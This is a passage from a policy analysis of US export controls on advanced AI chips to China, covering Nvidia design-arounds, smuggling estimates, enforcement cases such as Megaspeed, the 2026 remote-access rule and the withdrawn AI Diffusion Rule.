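Each design-around let Chinese companies lawfully buy strong chips for a time, and they had good reason to think that time would end. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about $1 billion of it for some 100,000 A800s due that year and the rest for delivery in 2024. Two months later BIS brought the A800 under control, too late to affect chips that had already arrived.

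Some companies had asked for more time to prepare for the October 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile supercomputer parts and acquire key chipmaking equipment. Even so, it allowed thirty days before most of the October 2023 revision took effect. On 23 October, six days after announcing the revision, the government told Nvidia that the revised requirement now applied immediately to its strongest data-centre chips.

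The H20 followed a similar pattern. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, just before the licence requirement. It is hard to tell how much of this was stockpiling, because companies also needed chips to run a popular model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released that January. The 2023 orders came during a similar rush, after the success of ChatGPT. In both years, a company could have placed the same order early because it needed the chips and because it feared a ban.

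The A800 was on sale for about a year, and the chips delivered in that time kept working after BIS decided that China should not have them.

BIS took comments on the October 2022 rule only after issuing it, so problems had to be fixed later. It acknowledged that it had expected some unintended effects, and it received 43 relevant responses. Several concerned products, such as encryption equipment, that BIS had classified under other headings but that still needed a licence if they exceeded the chip limits. Companies' compliance systems could not easily handle products that belonged in two categories. BIS fixed this a year later by naming nine headings to check.

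### The gaming cards

The October 2023 revision also covered Nvidia's top consumer gaming card, the RTX 4090. The earlier control did not apply to the card because it lacked fast links to other chips. The revision dropped link speed as a criterion, and the card's TPP of 5,285 was over the limit.

BIS had tried to avoid this kind of harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the revision excluded certain chips made for uses outside data centres, including some high-end gaming chips. But the exclusion covered only chips with a TPP below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 was about 10 percent above that. Exporters could still send the RTX 4090 to China if they notified BIS first.

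Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers, with 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Chinese gamers lost some performance, and the standard 4090 became harder to get. This harm is small compared with a company losing a whole market. It is also less clearly a harm to bystanders than it seems, because the same hardware can run AI models.

Similar cases will become more common if the limit stays where it is. A limit of 4,800 covered almost no consumer hardware in 2022, but consumer hardware keeps improving. The same problem led officials to raise the MTOPS limit in the 1990s, because the alternative was to require export licences for desktop computers.

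A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time for the chips it is meant to restrict, because a chip that Nvidia designs to stay under it falls further behind the company's best products with each generation. The A100 barely exceeded the limit of 4,800, while according to National Law Review (2026), the newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, more than eleven times the limit. Raising the limit would spare more gamers but narrow that gap.

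### Is a design-around a failure of the rule?

A limit also defines what a company may still sell, so not every one of these chips is a loophole. If BIS had wanted to stop all sales of AI chips to China, it could have banned them without setting any numbers. In 2022 it called its approach calibrated and said it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. On this view, a narrow rule should lead companies to make weaker chips for China. The buyer gets less computing power, the American company keeps a customer, and Chinese chipmakers face a competitor in their home market.

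In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day. The published limits still allowed Nvidia's H20, and despite her warning the company sold it without a licence until April 2025.

A better test is whether the permitted chip still provides what the rule was meant to deny. The A800 and H800 did, because they kept all the AI arithmetic performance of the controlled chips. BIS itself found that some uncontrolled chips were nearly comparable to controlled ones for training AI models. The A800 and H800 were hardly weaker for their main purpose, so the narrow rule cannot be defended on the grounds that it permitted only weaker products.

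The H20 is harder to judge. BIS had explained the 2023 limits mainly in terms of training, and the H20 was a poor chip for training, so by that standard the revision worked. But in the same document BIS said it was worried about China's use of such chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models for military purposes. Deployment means running models, which the H20 did well. Nvidia stayed within limits that covered only part of the stated concern. The fault lies mostly with BIS's choice of measure, since Nvidia could hardly have been expected to guess a memory limit that did not yet exist.

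Vaguer rules would be harder to design around. BIS could require a licence for any chip "useful for advanced AI" and decide case by case. But sellers would have to ask BIS about almost every product, including gaming cards, and officials would have wide discretion to favour one company over another. Even a future treaty on AI chips would probably rely on numbers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers technical thresholds always imperfect but feasible, and recommends that governments monitor and renegotiate them.

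A regulator can make a numeric limit harder to get around by testing the draft as a chip designer would. For the 2022 limits, that would have meant asking how useful an A100 would be with slower links, and for the 2023 limits, what the best chip with a TPP just under 2,400 could do with the fastest possible memory. Engineers could have answered both questions before the rules appeared. Such testing would not have solved the older problem of clusters, because a limit on single chips doesn't restrict how many are used together. BIS addressed clusters in the remote access rule, which adds up the TPP of many chips.

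## How did controlled computing power still reach barred users?

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips got their computing power mainly through diversion and remote access. Diversion means that controlled chips reach a buyer or country not authorised to have them, while remote access means renting the use of chips in a distant data centre. Diversion was illegal throughout, but renting looked lawful to most companies until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule to restrict it.

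### How many chips did smugglers move?

All totals for smuggled chips are estimates because smugglers do not publish their sales. CNAS (2023) simulated the two smuggling routes it considered most likely and forecast that Chinese buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried, assuming BIS's enforcement funding stayed about the same. At the time, there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips. In written testimony to a House committee, the analyst Gregory Allen cited industry sources who said that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. In mid-2024, reporters at The Information interviewed people from eight separate smuggling networks, and each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

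The forecast soon looked low. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a working paper for CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their model used public evidence and allowed for the chance that some of it was wrong. Some of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist considered these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Traders can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips.

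The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. Indictments and investigative journalism pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI also estimated the true total, with a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

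Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful purchases and its own factories. If that is right, smuggled chips made up between a fifth and more than half of China's total. Even the low end would be a serious leak, and the high end would make smuggling China's largest source of computing power. A share far below this range is hard to reconcile with the documented cases, although indictments are only allegations and the same chips may appear in more than one news report.

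Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The Financial Times found more direct evidence in sales contracts and company documents, which showed about $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips on sale in China (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

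### Prosecutions and penalties

By November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations. The departments of Commerce and Justice valued the semiconductors involved at billions of dollars in a joint statement, summarised in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Much of that value, $2.5 billion according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, comes from the case against three men linked to Super Micro.

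A smaller case shows how long prosecution can take. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained controlled chips (Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026)). The men allegedly began conspiring in May 2023 and placed the order that October, 29 months before they were charged. The seller was asking questions by January 2024, when it noticed that one participant's company was based in China. Even if every controlled server had held eight H100s, a common configuration, the order would have been less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

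Smugglers could face long prison sentences. In another case, one defendant was awaiting sentencing and two others faced up to 20 and 10 years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But 17 defendants is a small number if smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, and smugglers weigh the chance of getting caught as well as the punishment.

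The joint statement also credited Commerce with an eighteenfold rise in export control penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all goods, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* lists three large recent settlements: $252 million from Applied Materials for chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence for chip design tools and $36 million from Bosch for sensors and car software. All three had supplied Chinese firms on the Entity List, and none of the cases involved smuggled AI chips. Large companies with American business can pay such fines, but a small intermediary can close and reopen under another name to avoid them.

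BIS can add intermediaries to the Entity List, which bars most sales to them, without waiting for a trial. From 2018 to 2024 it made additions every 35 days on average. After October 2025 it made none for more than a year, when the earlier pace would have produced about eleven rounds. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that smuggling networks keep finding new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the ones they use.

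Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back from listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing. BIS's small budget had little to do with this pause, so more money would pay for more investigators and licensing officers but would not change the decision.

### Megaspeed as a test of enforcement

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. US authorities suspect it of helping controlled chips reach China, which Megaspeed denies. Trade records show that its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of advanced AI equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. Megaspeed's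 LinkedIn profile lists two to ten employees (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*).

The table follows the joint statement up to the criminal investigation, and news reports after that.

| Date | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce | Opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce | Asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
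| June 2025 | BIS and Singaporean officers | Inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive |
| June 2025 | Nvidia | Put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| After the inspection | Justice | Took the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 13 November 2026 | Treasury | Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for not listing the company |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice | Published their account of the investigation |
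| 23 November 2026 | Commerce | Put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List |

The government noticed the company early but took 17 months after the inspection to restrict it. Nvidia had stopped selling to it long before, for reasons neither department explained.

The joint statement presents the move to the Justice Department as a normal next step. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a less orderly account from the New York Times. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior Commerce official in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact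 could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

A criminal case does not fully explain why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed. Prosecutors must prove a crime, but BIS based the listing on the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users. The government could have acted on that risk while the investigation continued, though prosecutors may have had reasons to keep other agencies away from their suspect.

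The other explanation is political. Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured a listing, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*). But according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury adds companies by majority vote. If Bessent's account is right and Treasury took part, three of the five members supported the listing, though Commerce chairs the committee.

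Axios reported that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for a listing since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because it could worsen trade tensions with China. It also reported that Bessent challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House on 5 November, but Commerce said no such conversation took place (IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*).

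Megaspeed has said since December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. IBTimes UK notes that the three have not publicly confirmed this account. Nvidia, which had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list six months earlier, said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and had received no evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*).

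Singapore's police are also investigating Megaspeed, but only for suspected breaches of Singapore's own laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it says it does not condone companies using the country to get around them. American inspectors checking compliance with U.S. controls in Singapore therefore depend on the help of a government that has not adopted those controls.

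The companies listed with Megaspeed include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which lent Megaspeed money in 2024. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, probably went too far in arguing that the listing would have no effect. His reason was that BIS had left out a provision that applies US rules to products made abroad, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026)). Morrison Foerster notes that a separate US rule still controls advanced computing products made abroad, whatever their destination. Megaspeed would also need a licence under the new requirements for Singapore and Malaysia. The omission could matter more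 for less advanced equipment.

As of late November 2026, the government had announced no charges against Megaspeed. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba was the company's largest customer, which makes the case hard to judge from outside. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips and a big Chinese customer might be sending the chips to China, or it might equally be keeping them in Malaysia and renting them out, which most lawyers thought was legal. Sales records alone could not show which was happening, but an inspector could find out by checking whether the chips were still in Malaysia.

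### Renting what a company could not buy

An export control applies when an item moves from one place or holder to another. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips and a company in Beijing uses them over the internet, the chips stay in Malaysia. For this reason, BIS earlier advised that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity. But the distinction matters little in practice for AI, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own.

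In October 2023, BIS extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop shipments reaching China through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also required a licence for chips going almost anywhere if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But the rule did not expressly cover a data centre that bought the chips itself and rented them to a Chinese customer, as National Law Review explains.

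The Commerce Department took a different approach in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have given the government information about rentals without banning them. Its main weakness for this purpose was that it covered only American providers and foreign resellers of their services, so an independent cloud company in Singapore would not have had to report. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without some check like this on customers, the government can't enforce its existing policies or learn how people get around them.

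The next attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have restricted China's access to computing services as well as chips, but BIS dropped it. In May 2025 BIS instead warned suppliers about data centres that trained AI models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq, BIS described such work as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but did not prohibit ordinary commercial rentals.

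*US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li) reported that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the gap, by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill had not become law by November. Also in January, BIS required Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 to screen out unauthorised remote users as a condition of their licences. A data centre in China that bought American chips thus had stricter duties to check its remote customers than many data centres outside the country.

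Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there serve many customers, and not all of the growth came from Chinese demand, but some projects were clearly aimed at it. One Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in overseas data centres (MeriTalk).

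The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The new rule may prevent the second projection from coming true. These projections can't be added to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of the total at the end of 2025, because the dates differ and one total may include rented chips abroad while the other leaves them out.

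Renting has drawbacks for Chinese companies too, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while the US government has no control over smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre. For the United States, renting is therefore the less harmful of the two routes, provided that someone knows who the customers are, but the US government mostly did not know.

### What the remote access rule requires

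The rule requires a licence to supply some data centres abroad with advanced AI chips or servers containing them. The requirement applies when the seller knows that the data centre will give Chinese or other covered companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of all the chips involved. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any of 22 arms-embargoed countries.

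At the H100's TPP of 15,832, the limit works out as:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96*

A data centre therefore crosses the line with 758 H100s. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
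| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low for AI work, since the largest clusters hold many thousands of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. Four of the newest racks already exceed the limit, and like earlier limits on single chips, it will get tighter as hardware improves unless BIS raises it.

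The limit applies to the computing power available to covered companies, whatever the size of the data centre. Sites that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading its Chinese customers' work across them.

If a data centre cannot or will not tell a chip seller how it checks its customers and their owners, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. The rule also covers indirect use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it can apply when a data centre's customer is outside the embargoed countries but trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Under that reading, a European developer with a Chinese client could create a problem for its data centre and for the company that supplied the chips.

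If chips already installed are later switched to a prohibited use, the rule treats the switch as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though nobody moves the chips. Whoever holds the chips must get the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Sellers must warn buyers about this. The rule also still applies when a manufacturer builds American chips into a foreign product, however small their share of its value.

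Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face future export restrictions. BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, so a Chinese customer will not necessarily lose access. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

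A data centre needs no licence for computing used only in commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos online, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Operators headquartered in the United States are not exempt from the data centre control. Chips inside the United States have not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover a Chinese company renting them from an American data centre.

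The new licence requirement covers five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It applies to shipments to each country and transfers within it, whatever the chips will be used for. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement with an exception for approved organisations. Commerce can add more countries, and The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

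The requirement for the five countries targets diversion and the data centre control targets renting, and a data centre in Malaysia may need to satisfy both. The exemption for American companies is convenient for the largest cloud providers but gives them an advantage over local competitors that have done nothing wrong.

**Foreign chip designers.** A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay a factory abroad to make it. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre products unless the factory could show otherwise. It could do this if BIS had approved the designer or the packaging company, or if the designer met the criteria for "authorised" status, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set out that April. The November rule narrows these options depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

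Under the change, only designers headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of favoured countries can still count as authorised. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. A rule about remote access to data centres could therefore hold up an Israeli firm's chips at a Taiwanese factory, even if the firm has no Chinese customers.

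### Were the earlier rentals illegal?

When BIS issued its new rule, it also stated that the October 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China had always covered more than deliveries to that entity. In its reading, the control also applied if the entity bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

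A reasonable argument supports BIS's reading. If a data centre buys chips to serve one Chinese tenant, those chips are in an ordinary sense "for" the tenant. The reading also concerns the chips' original export, so BIS could argue that it is consistent with its advice that the rules did not cover computing services. A provider with a few small Chinese customers would not meet the test.

BIS's conduct makes the argument much less convincing. It published no such test for three years, and it backed the Remote Access Security Act. In a May 2025 warning, it treated training for Chinese companies as a sign of possible military use, which would have been odd if that training was often illegal anyway. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review treats them as a retroactive ban.

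Companies that relied on the earlier advice may supply the evidence for a penalty if they report themselves, but they may face a larger one if they stay silent and BIS's reading prevails. BIS could have offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed past rentals, which would have given the agency its first good record of how much computing power Chinese companies had used abroad.

### Early objections

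WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed the bill that would have settled the question. It also notes that, in the provision on existing data centres, BIS did not define "significant" or identify which prohibition a licence for those centres would lift. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the 12 million limit and how BIS combines linked sites. Both firms advise companies that must comply, so they have an interest in narrower rules, but the gaps they identify are real.

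Comments close on 19 January 2027, leaving BIS 29 days to make changes before existing data centres must have licences. Meanwhile, operators have to apply under the present wording, and BIS has to process their applications along with those for five more countries.

A strict limit on renting could also increase smuggling. National Law Review observes that companies had little reason to divert chips into China when they could apparently sell the same computing power there lawfully. If BIS refuses most licences, some of that demand will shift to Chinese chips and some may return to the black market, where nobody checks the customers. If it grants most of them, Chinese companies will keep much of their access, but BIS will learn who is renting the chips and how many they use.

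## What did the controls cost allies, third countries and home firms?

In January 2025, nearly two years before it extended its licence requirement to five more countries, BIS tried a much broader approach with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, but exempted buyers BIS considered safe. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the limits affected 120 countries, including China and 17 EU members.

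### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three groups. Buyers in 18 places could import chips with practically no restrictions: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing tight controls. Every other country was in a middle group, where buyers had four main ways to get American chips.

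| Route for the middle group | Limit | Counted towards the country's cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | No |
| Ordinary licences | The equivalent of 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the US | Yes |
| Approved local company | Up to 320,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2027 | No |
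| Approved company from the US or a favoured country | Less than 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one country, and at most 25 percent outside the favoured group | No |

Measured in H100s, the limit for small orders was:

*26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = 1,699*

The White House (2025) said that the great majority of orders were below this level, especially those from universities and hospitals. But the exemption was generous enough to weaken the national caps. Thirty companies that each imported the maximum would have brought in about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than a country's entire three-year cap, and none would have counted towards it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that a buyer could exploit this through shell companies, and suggested a limit of about 300 H100s instead.

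An approved local company could buy more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed all unapproved buyers in its country combined. To win approval, it had to meet strict American standards for data security, and BIS would examine its owners, suppliers and staff, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Only companies based in the United States or a favoured country could get worldwide approval, so a large American cloud provider could expand across the middle group under one authorisation while its local competitors applied country by country. However, the American provider had to keep most of its advanced chips in the United States.

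The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would by default refuse applications to send such weights outside the favoured group. The control did not apply to models with published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best of those, because restricting them would have achieved little when anyone could download a better model.

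### The case for worldwide limits

The rule's defenders argued that its worldwide reach would leave smugglers fewer places to go. After BIS required licences for the Persian Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment expected each new set of controlled countries to push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. The five countries BIS added in November 2026 included Brazil.

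The caps were a substitute for enforcement that BIS could not carry out, since a cap on imports is easier to administer than a check on how each chip is used. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets them as an admission that officials could not watch every data centre and were instead trying to reduce the number of spare chips worldwide that might eventually reach China.

The Biden administration also cared about where companies trained the most powerful models. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in April 2025 that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power and should be careful where they sent it (The National, 2025). BIS set the allocations for approved local companies about one generation behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models with military uses. The middle group could therefore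 have plenty of ordinary AI services but would depend on the United States and its close allies for the most powerful systems.

Officials hoped to use that dependence in negotiations. A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security policies with Washington's could double its cap. But the rule did not say how a country could join the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment considered this a mistake, because the prospect of joining would have given governments a stronger reason to cooperate.

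The caps on Poland, Portugal and Switzerland would have imposed costs for little security benefit. Global limits make sense if smugglers can move easily between countries, but the Carnegie Endowment judged that these three posed little risk of smuggling and recommended moving the whole EU into the favoured group.

### What the middle group objected to

The rule put ten EU countries in the favoured group and the other 17 in the middle one. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded in a *Joint Statement* that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". In a *Joint Statement* published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian foreign ministers warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market.

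The exemption for favoured countries depended on both where the chips were going and where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters. A Polish company's data centre in Germany would therefore not have qualified, even if a German competitor's data centre next door did. EU law is meant to let companies operate across borders on equal terms, and the American regulation would have made that harder for companies based in Poland or Portugal.

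Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said that Washington had not counted his country among its most trusted allies and that this would harm Poland, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). Polish commentators had expected better treatment for such a close military ally. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that countries in the middle group should forget about building their own superintelligence.

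The immediate effect on Poland's chip supply would have been small. According to Notes from Poland (2025), Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said the country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit. That is fewer than 5,000 advanced GPUs. He did not expect the limit to hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but thought it would become a problem later. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by a Polish foreign policy institute, reached the same conclusion.

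Even a cap that a country would not reach soon can do harm, because investors plan data centres years ahead and BIS had published no caps for the years after 2027. India, by contrast, was large enough to reach the cap quickly, so the Carnegie Endowment proposed a higher one for it.

### What the companies objected to

American companies lobbied hard against the rule. NVIDIA called it a "200+ page regulatory morass" drafted in secret, and said it was already undercutting American interests even though nobody had to comply yet. It also complained that the rule would control technology found in gaming computers. The White House said it had prepared the rule through ten months of talks with industry, Congress and foreign governments.

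According to GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that an "unintended consequence" of the caps would be to drive countries in the middle group towards Chinese AI suppliers, and compared this to the spread of Chinese 5G equipment. He named Switzerland, Poland, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia among the places where American companies had data centres.

Smith's prediction depends on whether China had enough good chips to export. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that the B30A, a weakened Nvidia chip designed for China, would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. A country that had used up its American quota could have added Chinese chips, but they would have been a poor substitute for American ones in the largest training runs and more competitive for running finished models.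 If the caps had lasted, China's chipmakers would also have had more time to improve.

Both companies had a commercial interest in looser rules. Microsoft could have applied for the worldwide approval and kept expanding, but the 7 percent limit would have restricted how much it could build in any one middle-group country. The Carnegie Endowment thought that limit added almost nothing to security, since approved companies already had to meet strict standards and stay within the overall 25 percent limit.

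### The withdrawal and the eighteen months that followed

BIS gave companies 120 days to prepare, which was unusually long for a chip rule. But its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set 15 May 2025 as both the last day for comments and the day companies had to start complying, so BIS would have had no time to fix a problem raised at the deadline. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

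Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, welcomed the decision and said his government had campaigned for it for months. It is hard to tell how much the allies' complaints influenced the decision. Polish Radio's Washington correspondent cited an earlier Reuters report that President Trump saw chip policy as leverage in trade talks. Worldwide caps set by formula would have left him less to bargain with, and American companies also wanted them removed.

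Older licence requirements still limited access to chips in the Gulf and Central Asia after the rule was dropped. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and both companies had to wait for licences under those requirements. The administration never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. The Carnegie Endowment used this example to warn against replacing the rule with dozens of separate deals, because the departments of State and Commerce had too few people to negotiate them.

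Meanwhile the government began to promote the exports that the rule would have limited. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages of AI technology, which American officials would then present abroad. Some foreign demand also came from political pressure. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the EU agreed to buy large volumes of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

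The EU went from facing a limit on how many chips 17 of its members could buy to promising to buy a lot of them. European companies need the chips and would have bought some of them anyway. But a purchase made under threat of tariffs is a cost if the buyer would have preferred to spend the money on something else, and counts of blocked exports don't include that cost.

The November 2026 rule formally removed the caps and the control on model weights. It kept the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for companies that import chips to make or develop products, according to Morrison Foerster.

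### What blacklisting Chinese customers cost American suppliers

Nobody had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, so their cost to American sellers is unknown. Economists have measured the cost of an older tool, the blacklisting of Chinese companies. The main study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper revised in 2025.

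The study took the names of Chinese organisations from the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists, one of military users and one of buyers BIS had been unable to check. It used a commercial database to identify their American suppliers. The share price analysis covered 156 suppliers and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed one of their customers.

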